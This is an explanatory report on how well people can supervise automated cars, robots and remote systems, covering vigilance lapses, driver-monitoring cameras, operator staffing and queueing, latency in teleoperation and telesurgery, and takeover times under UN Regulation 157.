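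What an employer should do depends on why operators miss hazards. Breaks and eye-tracking cameras make sense if their attention lapses. If operators become too cautious about raising an alarm, the company could tell them it won't blame them for stopping a vehicle unnecessarily. Better displays would help most if operators lose the ability to tell hazards apart.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) argue in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* that supervising an automated car is also a classic vigilance task, because the driver must spend long periods watching for rare hazards that the car might miss. In a later simulator study by researchers at Rice and Texas Tech universities, drivers' ability to react to such hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Patricia DeLucia, one of the researchers, says the results suggest that the known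 difficulty of monitoring for rare hazards extends to automated cars (Rice University, 2019).

Comparisons with manual driving support the same conclusion. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, describe a simulator experiment in which drivers had to press a button when another vehicle had stopped unsafely. Drivers who steered for themselves performed as well at the end as at the beginning, but those using partial automation became worse at telling unsafe stops from safe ones and raised more false alarms. Greater caution about pressing the button can't alone explain this, because it should have reduced false alarms. In another study they cite, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with automation.

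Automation also makes it harder to understand what is happening, even for an operator who keeps watching. People who have been supervising a machine do worse when they have to take over than people who were in control all along, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. A driver learns by steering how slippery the road is and how the car responds. A supervisor gets less of this information and has fewer chances to test predictions about what the car will do. When the system fails, the supervisor has to work out what is happening before acting, with limited time and possibly rusty skills.

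Greater reliability can make both problems worse. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. A driver whose car needs help every few minutes stays informed. If the car needs help only once a month, it may still be much safer overall because it fails so rarely, but the driver's presence contributes less to that safety than a regulator might assume.

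### What a cabin camera can and cannot detect

On 10 September 2026, the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked for federal action over Tesla drivers who fall asleep while the car's driver-assistance software is on. His letter cited an NBC News report that identified 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas. Tesla says its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Krishnamoorthi asked whether regulators had evaluated the safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, when visibility is poor, or when drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection.

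Forty-three videos can't show how often this happens, and some of the drivers may have been pretending. But if even a few really were asleep, the monitoring failed to wake them or stop the car for at least as long as the video lasted. Tesla had already recalled about two million vehicles in 2023 to strengthen its checks on drivers' attention. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, contrasts the letter with Europe's approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which rested on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. Outsiders therefore have little evidence beyond the videos of how well the monitoring works.

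A camera with a clear view of the face can estimate where the head is pointing, whether the eyes are open and roughly where they are looking. That is enough to detect sleep or a long look at a phone. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

Such an alert might not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe. The operator looked down six seconds before the impact, and the NTSB estimated that full braking had to begin about two seconds before the impact to stop in time. With a three-second limit, the alert would have sounded three seconds before the impact, leaving about one second to look up, notice the pedestrian and brake. With a four-second limit, it would have left no time to react.

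The same camera might have helped much more by changing what the operator did earlier. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or longer. A three-second limit would have produced up to seven alerts, each with a report to her supervisor. She might well have put the phone away or never taken it out.

Cameras are much less useful for detecting what an operator is thinking about. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 volunteers drive a simulator past roadside billboards, once manually and once with partial automation, while a headset tracked their eyes. With the automation on, they were more likely to look at the billboards and recognise them afterwards. A camera that checks only whether the driver is looking out of the windscreen could easily count some of those glances as attention to the road. The experiment did not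 test how well the drivers could take over, so any effect on safety remains a hypothesis.

A driver can also stare straight ahead while daydreaming. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe studies in which brain recordings distinguished a wandering mind from a focused one, and others in which patterns in people's response times revealed an approaching lapse. Response times would be easier to collect at work than brain recordings. A remote station could present a small task every few minutes and measure how quickly the operator answers. This would test more than where the operator is looking, but it would also distract them.

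### Intervening when nothing is wrong

So far the worry has been an operator who does too little. People who are watching closely can also do too much.

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to monitor simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles around Coventry, England, for 15 minutes each. The vehicles often stopped, either for ordinary reasons such as a red light or because they were stuck. The participants had to decide which ones needed help and assign those to another operator. The border around each vehicle's video was green while the vehicle was moving, amber once it had stood still for ten seconds, and red if the vehicle could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

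In each session, the researchers left out the amber alert for one vehicle's final stop. People intervened more often without the alert, whether or not the vehicle needed help, although the researchers had expected them to overlook more vehicles that did. People were also more likely to intervene when a stop lasted longer (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out.

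Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a preference for acting over doing nothing and to the tension an unfinished event creates. The alert reassured people that the vehicle had registered its own stop. That fits the results, but the colours suggest a simpler explanation. According to the instructions, amber meant a stop that was probably temporary and green meant that the vehicle had not stopped. A green border was therefore wrong for a stationary vehicle, and a careful operator might reasonably suspect a fault. The stop without an alert was also always the last one, so people's behaviour could have changed for other reasons by then.

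Intervening also had no downside for the participants, since they only passed the vehicle to an imaginary colleague. In a real control room, an unnecessary intervention occupies someone another vehicle may need. The amber alert also made people less likely to help vehicles that were stuck, so a display that reassures operators about harmless stops can wrongly reassure them about real failures.

The vehicle's report had the most influence on whether participants helped. They helped 92% of the time when its message included a request for help and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when the message didn't. An operator who follows the machine's assessment this closely adds little protection against failures the machine doesn't detect.

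### How many vehicles can one operator look after?

Companies want one person to look after many vehicles, because a remote driver for every car saves little money. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working again. If a car runs for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help 29 other cars before the first one needs attention again. One operator can therefore handle 30 cars, a number called the fan-out.

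The formula assumes that the cars need help strictly one after another, and that the operator switches between them instantly, understands each new scene at once and never takes a break. Suppose the operator needs 30 seconds to work out what is happening before the two minutes of help can begin. In the same one-hour cycle, the interaction time rises to 2.5 minutes, the neglect time falls to 57.5 minutes and the fan-out limit drops by a fifth, to 24.

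Requests arrive unevenly, so a control room also has to plan for queues. Suppose 100 vehicles each ask for help once an hour on average, and each request takes two minutes on average. That makes 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 3.33 operators constantly busy. Dividing 100 vehicles by a fan-out of 30 gives the same figure. Four operators can cover this average load, but requests can still queue when several arrive close together.

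The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed a formula for the same problem in telephone exchanges. Write c for the number of operators, a for the average workload (here 3.33) and s for the average length of a request. The probability that a request has to wait at all is

P(wait) = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a),

and the probability that it waits longer than a time t is

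P(wait > t) = P(wait) × e^(−(c − a)t/s).

With five operators, B is about 10.3 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 21.2, so 33% of requests have to wait. By the second formula, 28% of requests wait more than ten seconds.

| Operators | Share of time busy | Requests waiting over 10 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 62% | 118 seconds |
| 5 | 67% | 28% | 24 seconds |
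| 6 | 56% | 12% | 7 seconds |
| 7 | 48% | 4.5% | 2 seconds |

Four operators can handle the total workload, but most requests wait more than ten seconds because several often arrive close together. Seven operators can answer nearly all requests promptly because they are idle more than half the time.

Sharing operators among cars suits remote assistance much better than remote driving, because a ten-second wait matters little when a car has stopped safely but is far too long when it needs a person to avoid a collision.

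The model also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and that any operator can help any vehicle. Independence is the most dangerous of these assumptions, because one event can leave a whole fleet needing help at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, so some answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Mijares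 Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo doesn't disclose how many requests there were, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited. The imaginary fleet of 100 cars gives an idea of how fast such a backlog can grow. Suppose a power cut makes each car ask for help after ten minutes of driving instead of an hour. Seven operators, who had been idle half the time, can answer 3.5 requests a minute, but the cars now send more than that. The queue grows until about 58 of the 100 cars are stopped, each waiting nearly 17 minutes for an answer. Keeping up would take at least 17 operators.

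Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the cars don't affect one another. A stopped car can block a junction and hold up others, which may then need help. Confusing scenes could also take longer than two minutes to sort out. Staffing based on an average month would not account for these surges, since a single bad Saturday barely changes the average.

As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and is now giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars will then send fewer requests, which should shorten the queue, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions during a power cut. Waymo could instead keep more assistants on call for emergencies, but they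 would be idle for most of the year.

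## How much delay can a person tolerate while steering a system?

Steering, unlike answering a stopped car's request, takes many small corrections, and each one depends on seeing the effect of the last. If the video arrives late, the driver corrects an error that has already changed. The car swings past the intended line, the driver notices too late and steers back too far, and the car overshoots in the other direction.

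*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* reports that delay also makes drivers lose track of where the car is and which way it is pointing, especially in curves, and that compensating for this takes mental effort.

### The crossover model

In the 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed a model of how pilots make such corrections. They found that people adapt to the machine they are controlling. A pilot anticipates more with a sluggish aircraft and smooths out corrections with a twitchy one, so the pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way in either case. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the combination as a gain, a time delay and an integrator, which accumulates its input, as a car's heading keeps changing while the steering wheel is turned.

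In this *crossover model*, the operator corrects at a rate proportional to an error that is already out of date:

rate of correction now = w × (error T seconds ago).

The total delay T, in seconds, includes the operator's reaction time and every delay in the machine. The gain w, in radians per second, measures how strongly the operator corrects. If w is 3, an error of one degree leads to a correction of three degrees per second. Engineers call w the crossover frequency because the operator can cancel out disturbances slower than w but not faster ones.

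The safety reserve is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × w × T.

A swing from left to right and back again is a cycle of 360 degrees. A correction that arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late pushes the car further off course. The integrator adds 90 degrees of lag because heading takes time to build up, and the delay adds w × T radians, or 57.3 × w × T degrees. The margin is what remains of the 180 degrees after subtracting both lags. It reaches zero when w × T equals π/2, or about 1.57, and beyond that the swings grow.

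Suppose a car is pointing four degrees too far to the right. The driver has a delay of 0.25 seconds and corrects with a gain of 3.

| Situation | w (rad/s) | T (s) | Phase margin | What happens to the four-degree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added latency | 3 | 0.25 | 47° | The car overshoots by 1° and settles |
| 0.3 s of latency, same corrections | 3 | 0.55 | −4.5° | The car swings 4.6° to the left, then 4.9° to the right, and so on |
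| 0.3 s of latency, gentler corrections | 1.36 | 0.55 | 47° | The car overshoots by 1° and settles, but takes 2.2 times as long |

The driver can therefore restore the original margin by reducing the gain to about 1.4, but every error then lasts longer. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds, and gentler steering lets it drift further before it returns to its line.

The figure of 0.25 seconds is realistic. *Delay of Visual Feedback in Aircraft Simulators* (Ricard and Puig, 1977) gives an average reaction time of about 250 milliseconds when a person has to choose between responses, and about 150 when there is only one. It also reports that pilots usually work with a gain of 3 to 5 and a margin of 25 to 45 degrees. Dividing the margin by the gain gives the additional delay a pilot could absorb without changing technique, which ranges from about 90 milliseconds (25 degrees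 at a gain of 5) to about 260 (45 degrees at a gain of 3).

The research car in Luxembourg had a measured delay of 499 milliseconds. The driver's own delay of 0.25 seconds brings the total to about 0.75 seconds. Keeping a 47-degree phase margin would then require cutting the gain from 3 to 1.

The model underestimates how much delay a driver can tolerate in some kinds of driving, because it assumes the operator sees only the current error. A driver who sees a bend coming can turn the wheel early to allow for the delay, but can't do this for a gust of wind or a skid. The model also assumes a practised operator who is already steering. Someone who has only been monitoring the car would need extra time to regain control.

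### What happens in remote driving experiments

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, had 25 people remotely drive a simulated car past hazards such as roadworks, a faulty traffic light and pedestrians getting off a bus. Each person made five drives, with different combinations of added latency (0, 100 or 300 milliseconds) and video quality. The simulator already took about 413 milliseconds to show the effect of turning the wheel, so the total delay in the drives with added latency was roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds.

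With 300 milliseconds of added latency instead of 100, participants reversed the steering wheel more often, as one would expect of people correcting their own overshoots. Their average speed did not change significantly. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 7.55) is compatible with both fewer crashes and many more. Participants' heart rates apparently rose by 12 beats a minute, but the heart data deserve little weight because the results also show longer intervals between heartbeats, which contradicts a rise.

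Even the best condition in this experiment was slow, so the experiment can't show how much delay it takes to harm performance. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Neumeier and others in which adding 150 milliseconds of latency made no significant difference. Adding 300 clearly worsened driving around pylons, although people often coped with it in simpler or slower manoeuvres. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot along a course at six delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds, and their performance first fell significantly between 200 and 300.

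These results roughly match the model's range of 90 to 260 milliseconds. But a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect, so a delay that makes "no significant difference" may still do some harm.

The threshold can be much sharper when a machine does the steering. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), which covers 180 runs, an automatic lane-keeper failed abruptly as the one-way delay rose from 150 to 225 milliseconds. This is probably because a program with fixed settings keeps correcting just as strongly until the loop becomes unstable, whereas a person notices the wobble and eases off. Developers who test a remote driving system with a program in place of the driver could therefore misjudge how much delay a person can tolerate. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) adds trials with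 people because its simulated operator can't reproduce human prediction and adaptation.

In those trials, commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the vehicle over a real wireless network, and the return path took about 300. Under the crossover model, this imbalance shouldn't matter, because only the total delay enters the formula. An experiment with unmanned ground vehicles by Luck and others, which Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also summarise, supports this. People took longer to finish when the delay was longer, but it made no difference which direction was delayed.

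### Why a varying delay can be worse

With practice, a driver can learn to allow for a steady delay. At 50 km/h, a constant 300 milliseconds means the car is always 4.2 metres ahead of its position on the screen. If the delay varies between 100 and 500 milliseconds, that distance varies between 1.4 and 6.9 metres, and the driver can't tell from the picture how far ahead the car is.

Variation in latency also makes it hard for a driver to choose how strongly to correct. In the crossover model, a driver with a gain of 2.5 and a reaction time of 0.25 seconds stays stable up to about 0.38 seconds of latency. A link that averages 0.2 seconds is well within that limit. But if the latency rises to 0.5 seconds for a few seconds, the same steering makes the car swing more and more widely. To be safe, the driver always has to steer gently enough for the link's worst latency.

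There is less experimental evidence on variable delay than on steady delay, but it also suggests that variation makes control harder. Davis, Smyth and McDowell (2009), in *Mitigating the Effects of Time Lag on Driving Performance*, found that variation in the lag significantly worsened simulated driving. Cauchi and colleagues cite several other studies in which people coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. The review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* calls effective operation nearly impossible when latency is both long and variable. That may be true of fast driving, but a person can still guide a slow vehicle over such a link by stopping often.

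Engineers can turn a varying delay into a steady one by holding back the pictures that arrive early. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite tests on a 4G network in US cities with an average delay of 82 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 29.5. If the system showed every picture 141 milliseconds after it was sent, about 98% would arrive in time, assuming that the delays follow a normal curve. The delay would be predictable for the driver, but 59 milliseconds longer on average. Real networks tend to have more extreme delays than a normal curve allows, so some pictures would still come late.

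### Moving and waiting

When the delay reaches several seconds, steering gently enough to stay stable becomes impractical. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. An operator on Earth with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds would have to reduce the gain from 3 to about 0.26 to keep a 47-degree margin, which would make each correction more than eleven times slower.

When the delay is long, people make a small movement, stop, wait until they can see the result, and then make the next one. Ricard and Puig describe experiments by Leslie in 1966 on the remote control of spacecraft, with delays of up to ten seconds. As the delay grew, operators corrected more and more slowly until they switched from continuous control to this *move-and-wait* strategy.

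Moving and waiting avoids the growing swings because the operator never corrects an error before seeing the effect of the previous correction. But it takes time. Ten separate movements of a lunar vehicle would involve 26 seconds of waiting for signals. It also works only if the machine stays put between movements, as a lunar rover does, which rules out a car in traffic or an aircraft in flight.

When a task is delicate, operators sometimes wait for feedback even at much shorter delays. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes a simulated task in which operators guided a robot to targets of two, four and eight centimetres with added latency. The operators overshot, waited for feedback and reversed their corrections, which slowed them down. Reducing latency below about 100 milliseconds saved little further time.

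### Remote surgery

Surgeons need more precision than drivers, but they can usually pause, because most tissue stays roughly where it is. The first long-distance operations involved moderate delays. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* reports a total delay of 155 milliseconds for the first transatlantic gallbladder removal, and round-trip delays of 135 to 140 milliseconds for 21 operations between two Canadian hospitals. None of the 21 operations had major complications during surgery.

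*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial, which assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery for prostate cancer or kidney tumours. Remote surgeons operated from 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away. A local surgeon with a back-up console could take over if the remote system failed.

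Nine patients withdrew before surgery. All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure was an operation postponed after equipment crushed a cable. Remote surgery was allowed to lower the chance of success by at most ten percentage points, and the result was well within that limit. But 32 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. The operating team also judged the success of its own operations, although it used criteria set in advance.

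The trial provides little evidence about how much delay a surgeon can tolerate, because it tested only short delays. The hospitals used dedicated lines with an average round-trip network latency of 20 to 48 milliseconds, not counting delay from the cameras, computers and robot. Each surgeon had performed more than 500 robotic operations. The result shows that experts can operate safely over a very good connection with a colleague standing by.

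Evidence at longer delays comes from small series without a comparison group. The review *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* includes 29 kidney operations with a typical total latency of 176 milliseconds and 15 adrenal operations with about 32 milliseconds. Even with a short delay, the surgeon may be unable to finish remotely. In *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, the average latency was only 12 milliseconds, but the team had to complete one of the five operations locally.

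### Limits in numbers

The best-known official limits come from MIL-F-8785C, a 1980 US military specification for aircraft handling. After the pilot applies force to the stick, the aircraft must begin to respond within 0.10 seconds for Level 1, 0.20 for Level 2 and 0.25 for Level 3. Level 1 means the aircraft is clearly suitable for its mission. At Level 3, the pilot can still control it safely, but with too much effort or too little precision to do the mission properly.

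*Effect of Time Delay on Flying Qualities* (Smith and Sarrafian, 1986) explains that these limits came after early aircraft with electronic controls, including the space shuttle, had trouble with delay. Moorhouse and Woodcock drew on a literature review and discussions with civilian and government specialists to write the specification's background guide.

Smith and Sarrafian then present flight tests that cast doubt on the limits. The experimental X-29A jet had a Level 3 delay in some flight conditions, but its handling in precise formation flying was on the border between Levels 1 and 2. Nearly half the delay came from the springs and dampers that give the stick its feel. In a follow-up test in a modified Learjet, one pilot made 17 landing approaches without knowing which settings were active. With a total delay of 0.27 seconds, the pilot rated the aircraft 4 on a scale from 1 (best) to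 10 when much of the delay was in the stick, and 7 when most of it came after the stick. With a total delay of 0.15 seconds, the pilot rated both arrangements 2.

One flight by one pilot can't establish a new limit, but it suggests that operators handle a delay they can feel in the hand more easily than the same delay later in the control path, perhaps because a slower stick also smooths the aircraft's response. If so, two remote driving systems with the same total latency could be very different to drive. Tolerance for delay also depends on the task. Smith and Sarrafian show that pilots' ratings fell much more steeply with delay when the pilots had to land on a particular spot than when they flew an easy, straight approach.

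The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1797A (Notice 2)* (1997) cancelled the standard that had replaced the specification and kept its technical content in a handbook for guidance only. The usual figures for remote driving are engineering targets and researchers' judgements, which rest on even less evidence.

| Figure | What it applies to | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 s | Delay from the force on an aircraft's stick to its response (Levels 1 to 3) | Problems with early electronic controls, published research and expert discussion; later flight tests cast doubt on it |
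| 83 to 125 ms | Delay in a flight simulator | Ricard and Puig call it "informal opinion", with support from several experiments |
| 100 to 150 ms | End-to-end delay in remote driving | A common engineering target, according to Cauchi and colleagues |
| 20 km/h | Speed of a remotely driven test car whose steering lagged by up to 750 ms | The judgement of the researchers behind *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, from about 250 seconds of recorded steering |

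The figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the control loop. A pilot looking out of a cockpit window sees the world without delay, so the military limits cover only the aircraft's response. The remote driving target must also include delays from the camera, the network and the screen.

### Ways of coping with delay

Driving more slowly is the simplest remedy. In 0.3 seconds, a car covers 1.7 metres at 20 km/h, compared with 4.2 metres at 50 km/h, and errors build up slowly enough that gentle corrections can fix them. The driver keeps full control of the steering and brakes. But a car doing 20 km/h on a fast road is a hazard to others, so this remedy also limits where the car can go.

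A *predictive display* compensates for delay by showing the operator an estimate of the current situation. In its simplest form, the computer uses the driver's recent commands to estimate where the car has moved since the camera recorded the picture, and marks that position on the screen. Davis and colleagues found that a predictive display significantly improved simulated driving with both fixed and varying lag. The University of Minnesota's *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles* describes a newer version that uses generative AI to predict the car's surroundings from data about half a second old. Early tests suggest it could help remote drivers.

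The car's own movement is easier to predict than the rest of the scene, because the computer has the driver's commands. Correcting for the car alone removes most of the error, since in half a second a car at 50 km/h travels almost seven metres, while a pedestrian walks about 70 centimetres. But the computer can't predict that a pedestrian will suddenly turn and step off the kerb. A display that fills in the whole scene might show a convincing picture of an empty road, and the driver would have to rely on it without being able to tell which parts were guesses.

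Prediction can also make the image jerky. Ricard and Puig describe this problem in a flight simulator that extrapolated the aircraft's position to hide the delay. Filtering out the fastest movements helped, but a filter also adds some delay.

The most thorough remedy is to let the vehicle make the fast corrections itself. Its computer can keep it in its lane or brake for an obstacle without waiting for the network, while the remote driver chooses the speed and route. The driver then has to respond only to slow changes, so a delay that would make direct steering unstable may be harmless.

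The driver loses direct control of the actions that have to happen fastest. If the car brakes by itself, the driver is no longer in the loop for braking, and if it also keeps to its lane, the driver has little left of the "constant and uninterrupted physical control" in Firlej and Taeihagh's definition. The driver may also disagree with the car, for example when it brakes for a drifting plastic bag, and any command to overrule it will arrive late. The more corrections the car takes over, the more the driver's job resembles remote assistance, where companies can accept longer latencies.

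## How long does a person need to take over or stop a system?

A driver whose car brakes and keeps its lane by itself has become a monitor. Many systems described as having a human in the loop work this way. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance lets a car help with steering and braking, but under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, "the responsibility remains with the driver". If the car makes a mistake, the driver must notice and step in. The operator in Tempe had the same job. Whether such a person really controls the car depends on how long they need to regain control and whether the danger leaves them that much time.

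The engineering body SAE International sorts automated cars into levels. At Level 2, the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request.

### The time budget

In a takeover, the machine detects a problem and alerts the person, who looks, understands the scene, decides what to do and acts. The machine then carries out the action. All of these steps must finish before harm becomes unavoidable.

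That deadline comes before the collision. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a broken-down lorry 200 metres ahead and has no room to swerve. At that speed, it would hit the lorry in 7.2 seconds. But stopping takes 48 metres even with hard braking (8 m/s²), so the brakes have to take hold within 5.5 seconds. The durations below are invented, but those for the driver add up to a realistic 2.7 seconds.

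| Step | Who | Duration | Time since the lorry came into range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and identify the lorry | Car | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Sound the alert | Car | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Look up | Driver | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |
| Understand the scene | Driver | 1.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Decide to brake | Driver | 0.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Move the foot and press the pedal | Driver | 0.7 s | 3.4 s |
| Brakes take hold | Car | 0.3 s | 3.7 s |

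The driver has 1.8 seconds to spare. If heavy rain prevents the car from detecting the lorry until it is 130 metres away, the deadline falls to 2.9 seconds, and the driver hits the lorry despite reacting just as fast. Better sensors can therefore help prevent a crash as much as a faster reaction can.

Researchers often use "time budget" more loosely, for the time from the takeover request to the collision. At 100 km/h, a seven-second budget in that sense leaves 5.3 seconds before hard braking has to begin.

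### What takeover experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

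The individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks differed widely. Participants in one experiment took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. In the slowest experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which isolates the effect of each condition better than comparing across studies.

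| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s (few studies) |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s (few studies) |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
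| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of only by sight | −1.41 s (few studies) |

Holding a phone would use up most of the 1.8 seconds the driver had to spare in the lorry example. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a fixed display could be safer.

In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver whose car asks for help on the motorway after months without a request has not had that practice, so will probably be slower than the published averages.

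Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. An earlier review of 25 studies found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of three, four, six and seven seconds, respectively. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with more time check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. The same distinction could explain why the studies that compared younger and older drivers found no consistent difference, although reactions slow with age.

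A measured takeover time therefore can't simply serve as a safe time budget. If drivers take over in three seconds when they have seven, giving them only three might make them hurry, but some would still be too late.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent transfers of control. They had 26 people hand over and resume control in a simulator, sometimes while monitoring the car and sometimes while reading a newspaper. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the participants were aged 20 to 52, drove at a simulated 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Reading made them slower and their times more variable. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice to design for the whole range of times, not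 just the average. The slowest driver may have been in no hurry, though, so 25.7 seconds doesn't show how quickly that person could have taken over in an emergency.

Newer work has not replaced these figures. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) gives the same average of 2.72 seconds and the same range. It warns that times in real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators. This is a serious gap because only five of the 129 earlier studies used a real car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studies takeovers in everyday driving, and its timing analysis draws on Eriksson and Stanton's argument for reporting full distributions.

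*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) is part of research on fitting the time budget to the driver. A car could request a takeover earlier from a tired driver than from an alert one. This can work before a motorway exit, which is known in advance, but a car that has only just detected a fallen load cannot make the request any earlier.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

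A takeover time usually ends at the driver's first measurable action. One common criterion is turning the steering wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, either of which a driver can do without understanding the situation.

The Tempe crash shows that a fast takeover can still come too late to help. The operator took over 0.18 seconds after the car's alert, well below the fastest average in the 129 studies, presumably because she was reacting to the road and not to the alert.

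Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by measures such as how hard the driver then brakes and swerves and how close the car comes to the obstacle. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a demanding task responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Drivers given more time took over more slowly but better. A fast average takeover time can therefore be a bad sign, because drivers may have had to act before they were ready.

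Judging a warning only by takeover time can mislead designers. Alerts that indicate where the hazard is did not shorten takeover times, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

To drive well again, a driver must also recover the feel of the car, including how strongly to correct. Researchers have no standard measure of takeover quality, so they can't easily compare recovery times across experiments. A regulator who wants to require "control" within a set time would first have to decide whether "control" means having hands on the wheel or driving competently.

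### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The best-known time limit for takeovers is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car without the driver's input on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

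When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. It also switches off any film or game on its built-in displays. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. After at least ten seconds without a response, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes by itself to somewhere safer.

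Ten seconds is therefore the earliest moment at which a working car may give up on its driver. It isn't a promise that the trouble is at least ten seconds away. How much warning the driver gets depends on the kind of event:

- **Planned events**, such as the end of the motorway. The car must ask early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At a steady 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it has to ask at least 524 metres ahead.
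- **Unplanned events**, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck. The car must ask as soon as it detects the event, however close that is.
- **Imminent collisions.** The car must brake hard or swerve by itself.
- **Severe failures**, such as a loss of braking. The car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once.

The regulation thus relies on the driver mainly for problems that can wait.

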